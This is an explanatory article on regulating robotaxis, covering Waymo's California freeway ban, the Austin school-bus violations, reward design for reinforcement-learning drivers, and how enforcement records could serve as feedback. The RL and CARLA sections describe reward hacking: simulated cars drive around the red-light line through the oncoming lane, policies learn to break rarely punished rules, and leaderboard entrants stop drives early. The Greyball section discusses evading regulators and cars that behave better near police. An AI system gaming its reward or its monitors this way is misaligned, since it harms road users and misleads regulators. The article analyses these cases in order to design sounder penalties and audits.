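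California's DMV issued its order on 11 November and made it public six days later. The order changed Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits to bar the company from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. Waymo can continue its service on ordinary streets. The DMV will lift the restriction only if it decides that Waymo has provided enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

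The latest reports, from the end of November, do not indicate that the DMV has lifted the order. Waymo has recalled 4,488 vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways while its engineers work on a permanent fix.

### Did the June recall fail?

Waymo told NHTSA that its update had improved how the cars handled freeway construction zones, but within four months of their return in late July, the cars were driving into closed lanes again. The DMV stressed that this had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

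The counts before and after the recall are similar. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But Waymo was expanding. It began freeway service in Miami in May and in Austin in September, and widened its California service area in August. If its cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn as in the spring, the rate per mile roughly halved. People outside the company can't calculate the change in rate without knowing how many freeway miles its cars drove and, ideally, how many closures they met.

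The incidents also come in clusters, so the counts are less informative than they look. The 13 spring entries cover only three days. If the software mishandles a closure, it will probably do so in every Waymo that reaches it that night, so seven incidents in one evening could have the same cause. A fleet could have seven incidents in one month and one the next just because the first month's closure was on a busier road.

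The spring and autumn incidents may also have had different causes. In Phoenix the cars missed signs on the ramps, while in the Bay Area they drove between cones. Waymo says the November recall covers "unusual circumstances" in which a car enters a closed lane and keeps going. A software team can fix every fault it finds and still be surprised by the next closure, because road crews don't always place cones the same way.

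### What the permit restriction changed

The DMV's order certainly changed how the fleet drove. It kept the cars off the freeway, and so out of freeway work zones. Criminologists call this incapacitation, and it works whether or not the offender has learned anything. Suspending a drunk driver's licence has the same purpose.

Waymo then went further than the order required by also taking its driverless cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it did so to evaluate its performance. The order may not have caused this wider pause. Waymo had already paused freeway rides across the country in May, apparently by its own choice, and it might have done so again after the Burlingame incident without the order.

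The nationwide pause was sensible, since a car that misreads cones in California will probably misread them in Arizona. But it also removed the most obvious comparison. If Waymo had kept driving on freeways in Phoenix, we could have checked whether its engineers improved the software faster where a regulator had closed the freeways to its cars.

The June recall and the November order differ mainly in who decides that the cars are ready. In June, Waymo chose the remedy, judged that it worked and began returning to the freeway 17 days after deciding on the recall. Under the November order, it must first persuade the DMV that the cars are ready. A fine requires no such approval, so a company can pay it and keep driving the same way.

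The restriction also keeps costing Waymo money until it solves the problem. Suppose that lost freeway trips cost the company $500,000 a week. Finishing the repair ten weeks sooner would save $5 million, which could pay for a lot of engineers. A single $5 million fine would cost the same as a ten-week ban but would give the company no reason to hurry once it had paid. However, a company losing money every week may also rush to declare the problem solved, so this kind of restriction works only if the regulator can check.

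That check will be difficult because, by the rule of three, Waymo's cars would have to pass about 3,000 freeway closures without entering one before the DMV could be 95% confident that they enter fewer than 1 in 1,000. Driving past the same row of cones 3,000 times wouldn't count, because the cars would be repeating one test. Waymo's ongoing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel could supply some of the evidence, provided the company counts every time a specialist has to steer the car away from a closed lane.

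## Can a driving system be trained on penalties?

After Waymo's school bus and work zone violations, engineers investigated and changed the software. A learning algorithm could in principle adjust the driving without their help by treating each penalty as a negative score. Researchers do train simulated cars this way, but the penalties come from the simulator, and police citations would be a poor substitute.

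### How a penalty changes the driving

In reinforcement learning, the program's method of picking actions, such as when to brake, is called the policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a drive. A simple reward might be

reward = kilometres of progress − 1,000 × collisions − 10 × rule violations

Suppose that every drive lasts the same time and the car averages 36 km/h. If it runs a red light instead of waiting ten seconds, it gets 100 metres further and gains 0.1 points. The violation costs 10 points, so the car ends up 9.9 points worse off, and training makes it less likely to run the next light. (These numbers are illustrative.)

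The penalty also has to affect earlier decisions. A car that speeds towards a light may be unable to stop when it turns red, so the real mistake came several seconds before the violation. Many algorithms deal with this by training a second program, the critic, to estimate how many points the car will still collect from its current situation. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describe a common way to score each action. Leaving out a factor that discounts future rewards, it is:

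advantage = reward + critic's estimate afterwards − critic's estimate before

If the critic's estimate was 5 points before the car ran the light and 5.1 afterwards, the action scores −10 + 5.1 − 5 = −9.9. After many such drives, the critic learns that approaching a light too fast usually ends badly, and its estimate for that situation might fall to −4. Accelerating from a situation worth 5 points into one worth −4 then scores −9 before the car has broken any rule. But the critic can learn this only if the same kind of mistake leads to a penalty many times.

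### Why police citations make poor training data

To collect enough tickets for training, a car would have to keep breaking the law on public roads. If parking officers ticket one illegal stop in 200, 1,000 tickets would take about 200,000 illegal stops. No regulator would allow a company to collect red-light tickets this way.

Citations also arrive late. A California notice can take three days to reach the company, and in that time a car that makes ten decisions a second would make about 2.6 million. The company may be able to find the violation in the car's log, but the notice identifies only the illegal turn, which a choice of route three streets earlier might have caused.

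By then, the company may have replaced the software. Proximal policy optimisation, one of the standard methods in Delavari and colleagues' survey, learns from driving by the current policy, so a citation that an older version received is of little use to it. Deep Q-learning stores past experience and can learn from it again, but the 12 citations that Waymo linked to its school bus fault would be a tiny part of a store containing millions of uneventful moments.

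### What a policy learns when most violations go unpunished

If the algorithm learned only from violations that police caught, it could learn to break the law. Running a light still gains 0.1 points, but now it costs 10 only when the car is caught:

| Share of violations caught | Average penalty | Average result of running the light | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | −9.9 | Stopping |
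| 5% | 0.5 | −0.4 | Stopping |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | +0.09 | Running the light |

By Becker's condition, a penalty above 100 points would make running the light unprofitable on average at a detection rate of 0.1%.

A large, rare penalty is still hard to learn from. If an algorithm updates the policy after every 100 red lights that the car runs, there is a 90% chance that none of those violations was caught. Most updates would therefore reflect only the benefit of running the light, however large the penalty. A human driver can slow down after reading about a fine, but this kind of algorithm learns only from the rewards it receives.

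### Penalising every violation in a simulator

A simulator avoids most of these problems because it tracks the position of every car and the colour of every light. A detector can deduct points the moment a car breaks a rule, and nobody gets hurt. Researchers can also repeat the same situation as often as they like.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained one policy on the equivalent of 57 years of driving in 8 to 10 days, using a single graphics processor. At ten decisions a second, that is about 18 billion decisions.

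However, the detector can penalise only violations of rules that somebody has programmed. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the research they reviewed covered only basic traffic rules, such as staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit. They found no reward that handled several traffic laws at once and allowed for justified exceptions. Formal rules like the German ones could let the detector check for more violations. A policy that obeys the rules in simulation may also break them on a real street, and Delavari and colleagues list the move from simulation to reality among the field's persistent problems.

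### Choosing the size of the penalty

Researchers often choose penalties by trying values and seeing how the car drives. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) trained a simulated car to control its speed on a road with one lane in each direction. After experimenting, they settled on a reward of 2 for stopping correctly at a red light or pedestrian crossing, a penalty of 10 for violating either or for stopping without reason, and a penalty of 50 for a collision.

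Those numbers can be misleading, because the total also depends on how often each penalty applies. The formula deducts 10 points for each one-second step in which the car is speeding, so a car that speeds for six seconds would lose 60 points, more than the penalty for a collision. The car had no collisions in 25 test drives with the policy trained for fast driving, so the imbalance may have done no harm there, but it could matter on a busier road.

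Braoui and colleagues' first attempt at a traffic-rule penalty failed because it measured the wrong thing, not because it was too small. It penalised the car for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light or crossing. With a long distance, the car stopped too early. With a shorter one, the car learned to avoid the penalty while still breaking the rule. They solved this by placing an invisible vehicle at the stop line whenever the car had to stop, so that the car approached the line as if it were following a stationary vehicle.

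### Rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined rewards from 19 research papers published between 2017 and 2020. They proposed eight "sanity checks" for finding mistakes. Failing any of the first four shows that the reward has a problem, while failing one of the others is a warning. The traffic examples in the table are partly theirs:

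| What to look for | Example in driving |
|---|---|
| Unsafe hints about how to drive | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from a pedestrian |
| Preferences that people would reject | The reward favours crashing over staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | The reward accepts a crash every few kilometres |
| Loopholes that the policy can learn | The car drives in circles to collect points for progress |
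| Missing outcomes | Nothing in the reward discourages blocking an ambulance |
| Outcomes counted twice | Two penalties cover the same repair bill |
| Tuning by trial and error | The designer adjusts the penalty until one algorithm drives well |
| An incomplete description | A paper omits the length of each time step |

To measure how much risk a reward accepts, Knox and colleagues compare three outcomes: the car stays parked, completes its trip, or crashes halfway. They then find the probability p of completing the trip at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

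score for parking = p × score for completing + (1 − p) × score for crashing

Take a 10-kilometre trip under the reward at the start of this section. Staying parked scores 0, completing the trip scores 10, and crashing halfway scores 5 − 1,000 = −995. Then

0 = 10p − 995(1 − p)

and p is about 0.99. This allows 99.5 completed trips for every crash, or one crash per 1,000 kilometres. A penalty of 1,000 points may look severe, but human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' comparison had about one police-reportable crash every 400,000 kilometres. To demand that level of safety, the penalty would have to be about 400,000 points.

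Knox and colleagues could calculate scores for nine of the published rewards, and seven gave a higher score to a drive that ended in a crash than to leaving the car parked. None of the nine required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest allowed crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated for such a driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. All nine came from research projects, so the results don't show what robotaxi companies use.

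A small collision penalty may help get training started, because with a very large one, a beginner policy that crashes constantly could learn to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves, or starting with a policy that already drives fairly well. Either approach would avoid keeping a penalty so low that a policy could score well despite far too many crashes.

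All eight research teams that explained their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error. This can produce a penalty that suits one algorithm on one set of roads and fails elsewhere. But changing a reward is reasonable if the car's behaviour shows that the reward measures the wrong outcome, as Braoui and colleagues found with their distance rule.

Knox and colleagues also considered using legal penalties as the part of the reward that makes a car obey the law. They found no obvious way to combine a fine, time lost in court and time in jail into one number. One possible solution is to measure every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. The designer would also need each region's traffic laws and penalties in a form that a computer can use.

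A legal penalty could count the same harm twice if training already includes a penalty for crashes, just as a red-light fine can when the manufacturer already pays for crashes. If running a red light has a one in 50,000 chance of causing a crash, and the crash penalty is 400,000 points, the system already loses an average of 8 points each time it runs a light. Another 10 points for breaking the rule would more than double that penalty.

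### Setting a cap instead of a price

Instead of choosing the size of the penalty, a designer can choose how many violations to allow. The algorithm then looks for the policy that makes the most progress without exceeding the cap:

maximise P, subject to V ≤ d

Here P is average progress, V is the average number of violations, and d is the cap. A standard way to solve this is to maximise

P − λ(V − d)

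The symbol λ (lambda) is called a Lagrange multiplier. It works as a penalty for each violation, except that the algorithm adjusts it during training:

new λ = old λ + step size × (V − d)

If the car breaks the rule too often, λ rises. If the car stays below the cap, λ falls, though never below zero.

Suppose the cap is one red-light violation per 1,000 kilometres and the step size is 0.01. Training might go like this:

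| Round | λ | Violations per 1,000 km | λ in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |

In our example, ten seconds are worth 0.1 points, so with a λ of 0.17, running a light gains points overall only if it saves more than 17 seconds. The designer didn't have to work that out in advance. A regulator would also find it easier to discuss a cap of one violation per 1,000 kilometres than a penalty of 0.17 points.

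The cap still lets the car commit the violations that save it the most time. For conduct that society wants to forbid, the designer could set the cap at zero, so that λ keeps rising as long as violations continue. Each serious offence needs its own cap, because under a combined cap on all offences the car could make fewer illegal U-turns and illegally pass more school buses.

How the designer counts violations also matters. If the cap is per kilometre, a car could stay under it by driving extra kilometres on empty roads. Counting violations per red light or per stopped school bus would prevent this. λ responds only to violations that the detector recognises, so a car that fools the detector can stay under the cap while breaking the law.

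### Cars that drove round the red light

Sisask and colleagues came across such a loophole in a project they eventually want to use on real streets in Tartu, Estonia. They used self-play, in which copies of the same policy control many cars and learn by driving among one another. The training used a detailed map of the city, without any recordings of human driving.

A car earned 0.25 points for reaching each waypoint along its route and lost points for running a red light. The researchers drew the red-light penalty at random between 0 and 1 for each car and gave the policy that number as an input. They randomised most of the other penalties too, so that a car would meet both careful and reckless drivers in training. They set the penalties to their maximum for testing.

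At the maximum penalty of 1 point for crossing the red line, stopping for a light should have been worthwhile. Waypoints were on average five seconds apart at the speed limit, so a car that waited ten seconds missed about two waypoints and lost only 0.5 points. But the line covered only the lane entering the junction, and some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the end of the line in the oncoming lane. A larger penalty would have made this detour even more attractive.

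Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 of the red-light violations that the cars committed in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. About 16% involved this trick. The other 84% occurred because the cars were trained on one definition of running a light and tested on another. In training, a car lost points if any part of it was over the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also recorded a violation if the light changed after the car had crossed the line but before it had fully entered the junction.

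The loophole may be avoidable. An earlier self-play system, Gigaflow, ran very few red lights in the same tests, although Sisask and colleagues believe its penalty was very similar. Its model was about ten times larger and trained on different maps, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car uses.

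For other rules, there was no direct penalty, and the results were mixed:

| Test | What the cars did |
|---|---|
| Turning from the correct lane | Succeeded in 127 of 128 cases |
| Meeting another car at a stop line | Never collided, but the car with priority gave way in 59% of cases |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crossing | Stopped in 39% of cases |
| Pedestrian walking across | Drove in front of the pedestrian in 15% of cases |

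The cars had learned to avoid collisions at junctions without learning who had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the cars' behaviour changed in only one of 63 cases. Driving this way might work among copies of the same policy, which can learn to anticipate one another, but human drivers expect the car on the side road to wait.

Adding the missing penalty is difficult because Sisask and colleagues had not found a general way to detect whether a car had properly given way. They suggest combining self-play with examples of human driving for rules like this one. Cars in their simulator also had perfect information about their surroundings, whereas a real car may not detect a cyclist hidden behind a van.

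The study also offers some evidence on the size of penalties. Cars hit the edge of the road more often when the penalty for doing so was very small, but above about 0.25 points, a larger penalty made no difference. One reckless driver was enough to cause a collision with another car, though, and nearly half of these collisions involved at least one car whose collision penalty was below 0.1. The study did not report how the size of the red-light penalty affected the number of red lights cars ran.

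### Learning from penalties given to others

A human driver can learn from seeing somebody else get a ticket, and software could do something similar. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied groups of simulated agents that could see every punishment in the group but otherwise learned separately. Each agent had a classifier that sorted other agents' behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a motivation to punish whatever the group disapproved of. Groups containing these agents developed shared norms.

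Rival robotaxi companies are unlikely to share their software, but they could all learn from a public list of police notices. A company could use these to train a classifier that estimates the chance that an officer would object to a particular manoeuvre. If the classifier estimated a 30% chance of an objection to a planned U-turn, and the penalty for an objection was 10 points, the reward would fall by 3 points. The car could learn to avoid the turn without first making it on a public road. The classifier might also help with vague terms, such as driving "reasonably", that are hard to turn into a formula.

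But a company would have to be careful with unreported violations. If police catch one illegal stop in 200 and the company labels the rest as approved, the classifier will learn that an illegal stop has only a 0.5% chance of being disapproved. The expected penalty is then 0.05 points, so a stop that saves 0.1 points is worth making. The classifier would have learned how often police write tickets instead of what the law allows. It might also learn where they patrol, which a company could use to avoid enforcement.

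People could reduce this problem by checking a sample of unreported stops and labelling the illegal ones. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents didn't need this step because they saw every punishment and the norms they were learning consisted of what the group punished, whereas traffic laws apply even where nobody enforces them.

### When penalties become a test score

Researchers also use penalties to compare finished driving systems. CARLA's public leaderboard sends each system along a set of routes and scores it on how far it gets and how many violations it commits. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current formula for each route:

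driving score = R × 1/(1 + total penalty points)

R is the percentage of the route that the system completes. Each violation adds penalty points:

- hitting a pedestrian: 1.0
- hitting another vehicle: 0.7
- hitting a fixed object: 0.6
- running a red light or failing to give way to an emergency vehicle: 0.4
- running a stop sign: 0.25

A system that completes 80% of a route, runs one red light and runs one stop sign has 0.65 penalty points. Its score is 80/1.65, or about 48.5 out of 100. (CARLA's sample result for a route with one red light shows a multiplier of 0.8, but the formula gives 1/1.4, or about 0.71.)

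The previous formula, described in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied the score by 0.7 for each red light the car ran. Two red lights left 49% of the score and ten left less than 3%. CARLA found that entrants had learned to exploit this by ending a drive early, before further violations could reduce the score, and changed the formula in March 2025 to stop them.

For example, take a system that runs one red light per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route:

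| Distance driven | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 3 km | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| 5 km | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| 10 km | 2.8 | 20.0 |

Under the old formula, the system would do best to stop after about 3 kilometres, even though the task was to finish the route. The new formula corrects this, so the system always gains by continuing.

This holds only if violations are spread evenly along the route. A system that completes 90% of a route without a violation scores 90. If it then finishes the route but hits a pedestrian in the last kilometre, it scores 50. A system that could predict a violation near the end would still score higher by stopping early. Stopping might be the right decision on a real street, but on the leaderboard it could also be a way to avoid the hardest part of the test.

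The score has another flaw that matters if a developer uses it as a reward. Over a complete route, running three red lights scores 45.5, while hitting one pedestrian scores 50. Training a policy to maximise the score would therefore favour hitting a pedestrian over running three red lights. Under the old formula, even two red lights scored slightly worse than hitting a pedestrian. CARLA also publishes the number of each type of violation per kilometre, which would show if a system ran fewer red lights but hit more pedestrians.

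## How to turn enforcement records into usable feedback

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin when it came to a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. While it waited, three cars passed the bus in the next lane, and the Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo and the car behind it drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.

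This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board. There was no crash. If police had cited all six vehicles, the citations would have looked much alike, although only one vehicle had stopped first and received a wrong answer.

Engineers at Waymo could also have misread a citation and looked for the wrong fault. The fault that Waymo repaired in November had also made cars stop for a school bus and then drive on too early. The old and new faults would look the same on the bus's camera, so an engineer with only the citation might conclude that the November repair had failed.

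The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the agency's findings, because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. A worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No" to the software's question, which explains why the car set off when it did. It doesn't explain why the software needed to ask, what the worker could see on the screen, or why that answer was enough to send the car past two extended stop arms. If the pictures were poor, Waymo should improve them. If the worker misread a good picture, better training or a second opinion might help. If the software had already detected the stop arms, engineers could stop it from accepting an answer that contradicts that detection.

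### What a useful record would contain

The best existing model for a record is a letter that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, sent Waymo about six weeks before the Oltorf Street incident in January. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks for most of what an engineer would want to know about every known case in which Waymo's cars passed a school bus. The middle column of this table shows what an ordinary citation for the Oltorf Street incident would contain.

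| Field | Citation | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 7:55 a.m. | Exact enough to find the moment in the car's log |
| Place | 1700 block of East Oltorf Street | GPS position, lane and direction |
| Rule alleged | Passing a stopped school bus | The section of the law and what the car did |
| Software version | Nothing | The exact release |
| Sensor log | Nothing | Video and data from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after |
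| Remote advice | Nothing | The question, the answer, the time of each and the worker's view |
| Severity | Nothing beyond the offence | Speed, distance from the nearest child, any injury |
| Outcome of a contest | Nothing until a court rules | The ruling and the reason for it |
| Cause | Nothing | What the investigation found |
| Fix | Nothing | What changed, when, and in which release |

NHTSA asked whether each incident led to a citation, but not whether a court later upheld it. Otherwise, it requested more information than the table lists. For example, it asked how Waymo first learned of each incident, which would show how many violations the company found without help from police. It also asked for a synchronised rendering of the path the software planned and the movements it predicted for other road users.

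Only the software version in an enforcement record can show whether a car had received a fix before a violation. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district listed at least five violations after Waymo had assured it of a fix. But Waymo took nearly two weeks to roll out the November update, so some of those cars may still have been running the old version. If so, their violations wouldn't show whether the fix worked.

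No single person can fill in all ten fields. An officer or a bus camera can supply the time, the place and the rule. The company has to add the version, the log and any remote advice, and should do so within days, before it deletes the data. The court's ruling, the cause and the fix may come months later, so the record has to stay open, and later entries must not overwrite the first allegation.

Each record also needs an incident number, because one event can produce several reports. NHTSA told Waymo to count a complaint and a field report about the same incident separately, and asked for a file number with each. Without incident numbers, the existing counts are hard to compare. NHTSA's latest inquiry lists eight citations from Austin's school district, according to Bot Mutiny. These may all be among the 19 violations that the district documented, but we can't tell from the totals.

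Counts also depend on the definition of a violation. NHTSA's request covers passing a bus that has only begun to extend its stop arm. A company that counted only passes made with the arm fully extended would report fewer violations from the same driving.

NHTSA had to write questions for this investigation, and Waymo had until 20 January, nearly seven weeks, to answer them. The agency can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. It asked Waymo for hardware and software versions, as it had in an earlier investigation. If companies had to file these details after every citation, investigators would already have them and could use the seven weeks to look for the cause.

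### Who gets to see it

In Austin, the school district reported violations to the police, who issued citations to Waymo, according to Education Week (2026). The district also wrote to Waymo to ask it to keep its cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school.

On 24 November 2025, the director of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo about the district's letter. In that email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had stopped operating at those hours and whether it had developed or installed a suitable fix. Waymo had finished installing its update a week earlier. She could have learned this before writing if there had been a shared record with a field for the fix.

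Waymo would also have to tell the right team about the January incident. If it sent every school bus citation to its driving software engineers, the people who train remote assistance workers and design their screens might never hear about the January incident.

Getting enforcement records to the developer is harder when a car has supervised driver assistance. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the person behind the wheel must watch the road and is still legally the driver. If the car runs a red light, the officer tickets that person. The penalty is reasonable because the driver was supposed to intervene, but it's nearly useless as feedback. The driver can't change the software, and Tesla, which can, may never learn of the ticket.

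In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. It followed reports (58, according to BGR) of cars breaking traffic laws while using the system, some by running red lights and others by entering oncoming lanes. NHTSA had compiled the reports from owners' complaints, news coverage and the crash reports Tesla has to file. Several of the red-light incidents had happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and the agency said Tesla had since dealt with the problem there.

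Tickets could reveal a pattern like Joppa, but only if somebody put them together. Ten drivers who each got a ticket at that junction would have ten separate court cases, with nothing to show that the same software had been driving.

A "driver assistance" checkbox on the ticket would be unreliable, because the officer usually can't see whether the system was on. A driver might blame the software to escape a fine, or keep quiet about it to avoid admitting that they weren't watching. The car's log is better evidence. The driver would still pay the fine, but the state could also send the developer the plate number and time of each ticket issued to a car with driver assistance. The developer would check the log and report to the regulator how many of the violations happened with the system engaged.

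Drivers may object to a car company learning about their tickets, and with good reason. Tesla also sells car insurance, so it would have another use for the information. The state would need to forbid that use. It could also withhold the driver's name, which the engineers don't need.

### How many encounters are enough?

A count of violations must be paired with a count of the opportunities to commit them. In its request, NHTSA asks how many times each Waymo has "encountered a stopped school bus". The equivalent would be the number of pick-ups and drop-offs for illegal parking, and the number of closures encountered for work-zone violations.

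If a fleet has been passing 1 in 1,000 stopped buses illegally, the rule of three says that about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that it has improved. Real improvements can still fail this test:

| True rate after the fix | Chance of 3,000 encounters without a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (no improvement) | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
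| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |

A fix that prevents nine violations out of ten would still lead to at least one in 3,000 encounters about a quarter of the time. A regulator that shut down every fleet with a new violation would therefore sometimes shut down one whose repair had worked. It could instead allow one violation and ask for more encounters, since about 4,700 with no more than one violation give the same confidence as 3,000 with none.

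These numbers assume that the record includes every violation. If cameras and police catch only one violation in ten, a fleet that hasn't improved would have one recorded violation per 10,000 encounters, and it would take 30,000 encounters without a citation to show the same thing.

Waymo's own count of its encounters with school buses can also be wrong. A car that mistakes a school bus for a lorry won't count it, and the buses it misidentifies may be the ones it's most likely to pass. A school district that logs where its buses stop could find the missed encounters by comparing its log with the positions of Waymo's cars.

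### When the record is wrong

A bus camera may flag a car that had already drawn level with the bus when the stop arm came out. Mistakes like this matter more as driving improves. Say that cameras wrongly flag 1 in 500 lawful encounters and catch every real violation. Over 100,000 encounters, a repair that prevents 90% of the violations would look like this:

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
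| Real violations | 100 | 10 |
| False flags | About 200 | About 200 |
| Total flags | About 300 | About 210 |
| Share of flags that are real | 33% | 5% |

The flags fall by only 30%, so a regulator who relied on them would think the repair had mostly failed. An engineer would have to review about 20 clips to find each real violation. Somebody therefore has to check the clips before they enter the record, preferably without knowing which software release the car was running.

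Court outcomes are limited evidence of whether a car was parked illegally. Dnistran reports that two of Waymo's parking cases in Austin were dismissed through a plea bargain. That closes a case without deciding whether the car was parked illegally, so it doesn't justify relabeling those stops as lawful. A paid fine isn't proof of a violation either. Waymo says it may contest citations it believes the city issued in error, but contesting a $115 ticket can easily cost more than paying it.

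The record should include the reason a case ended. If a court dismisses a case because the video shows a lawful stop, its ruling corrects the violation label, but a dismissal because the officer didn't turn up gives engineers no information about the driving.

Records should also keep blame in its own field, separate from what the car did. On Oltorf Street, the Waymo passed a bus with its stop arms out. Even if the company persuaded a court that the remote worker was at fault, engineers would still need the event in their data as an example of what the car must not do.

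### Violations that nobody reports

NHTSA opened its school bus investigation over a single incident. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it highly likely that there had been others. There had been, including one that Waymo found through its own monitoring and that did not lead to a citation.

A company could search its whole fleet's logs for such events every night, which no police force could do. A regulator could make this compulsory by requiring companies to run a standard set of checks on their logs and report every violation they find. The main objection is that companies might then search less thoroughly. The regulator can reduce that risk by treating reported violations leniently, punishing concealment harshly, and specifying the checks itself.

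A company that searches its own driving records for violations can miss those its software recorded incorrectly. In the January incident, the software may have recorded the bus as having no active signals after the remote worker answered "No", in which case a search for cars that passed buses with active signals would miss the incident. The bus's cameras did not rely on the software's record. Police reports and company searches fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both.

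Comparing the two lists can even give an estimate of what both have missed. Biologists count fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that in one term Waymo's search finds 40 violations and the bus cameras find 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The company found 24 of the cameras' 30, or 80%. If it finds 80% of all violations, then its 40 imply a total of 50:

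total ≈ (company's list × cameras' list) / number on both = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

The two lists together contain 46 different violations, so both methods missed about four. This estimate is sound only if the two methods miss violations independently. Heavy rain might cause the cars and the bus cameras to miss the same violations, in which case the true total would be higher than 50.

A fleet that reports all its violations will look much worse than human drivers, who report none of theirs. Austin's school district has recorded thousands of stop-arm violations in a school year, School Bus Fleet reports. Most were by human drivers, and the count includes only violations caught on camera. Self-reported counts are useful for comparing a fleet with its own past or with another fleet that runs the same checks. To compare robotaxis with human drivers, we should use only footage from the bus cameras,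 which film both, and divide each group's violations by its number of encounters with stopped school buses.

### Greyball and other ways to look good

A company that knows how the authorities measure it may improve its measured results instead of its driving. Uber's Greyball software is the best-documented case in the transport business. In 2014, Uber was operating in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission, and code inspectors tried to hail its cars to gather evidence. The New York Times revealed in March 2017 that Uber had used Greyball to identify people it suspected of being officials, based on signs such as repeatedly opening the app near a government office or using a credit card linked to a police credit union. The app showed those users cars that didn't exist, and if one of them managed to book a ride, the driver might cancel. Uber defended the tool as a way of refusing rides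 to people who broke its terms of service, then said it would stop using the tool against officials.

An inspector in Portland who relied on the app would have seen little sign of illegal rides. The enforcement record was empty because the company had kept the inspectors out of its cars.

Nothing in the accounts of Waymo's violations suggests that the company has done anything similar. But a robotaxi has cameras on every side and already has to recognise police cars to get out of their way, so making it drive more cautiously near them would take little extra programming. A company could also produce the same misleading record by doing something much less sinister, such as routing its cars away from the kerbs where officers write the most tickets.

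Random audits are the simplest defence. The regulator picks encounters after they have happened, so the company can't prepare for them. Suppose a company reports all its other school bus encounters as lawful, but 1% of them weren't. If the regulator reviews the video of 300 chosen at random, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.1% were unlawful, it would need about 3,000 videos for the same chance. The regulator could save most of that work by sampling more heavily from cases in which the car moved while the bus was still stationary.

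An audit could also test whether somebody has programmed a fleet to behave better near the police, by comparing how often its cars break rules within sight of a marked police car and elsewhere. If nobody has, the two rates should be the same.

Greyball also suggests how to run unannounced tests. Inspectors should book robotaxis through ordinary accounts, on ordinary phones, from places unconnected to the government. To test how robotaxis behave around school buses, a district could send out one of its regular buses with adults aboard instead of children and have it stop where robotaxis often pass. The bus has to look like all the others, or the company could learn to recognise it.

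Several measures together are harder to game than citations alone, because they can show how a company reduced its violations. If a company routes its cars away from school buses, its violations will fall, but so will its encounters with them. If it programs its cars to wait behind any yellow vehicle, its violations will fall, but complaints about blocked traffic will rise.

### Checking that a repair worked

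Engineers can begin by replaying the incident, feeding the recorded sensor data to the new software to see whether the car now stays where it is. For Oltorf Street, the most useful replay would keep the worker's wrong answer. If the new software still drives on after a "No", the same mistake by another worker could still endanger children, however well Waymo has trained this one.

In a replay, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, whatever the new software does. The car behind the Waymo followed it past the bus, so if the simulated Waymo remains stopped, the recorded car will drive through it. Engineers have to replace such cars with simulated ones that react, and the result then depends on how realistic those are.

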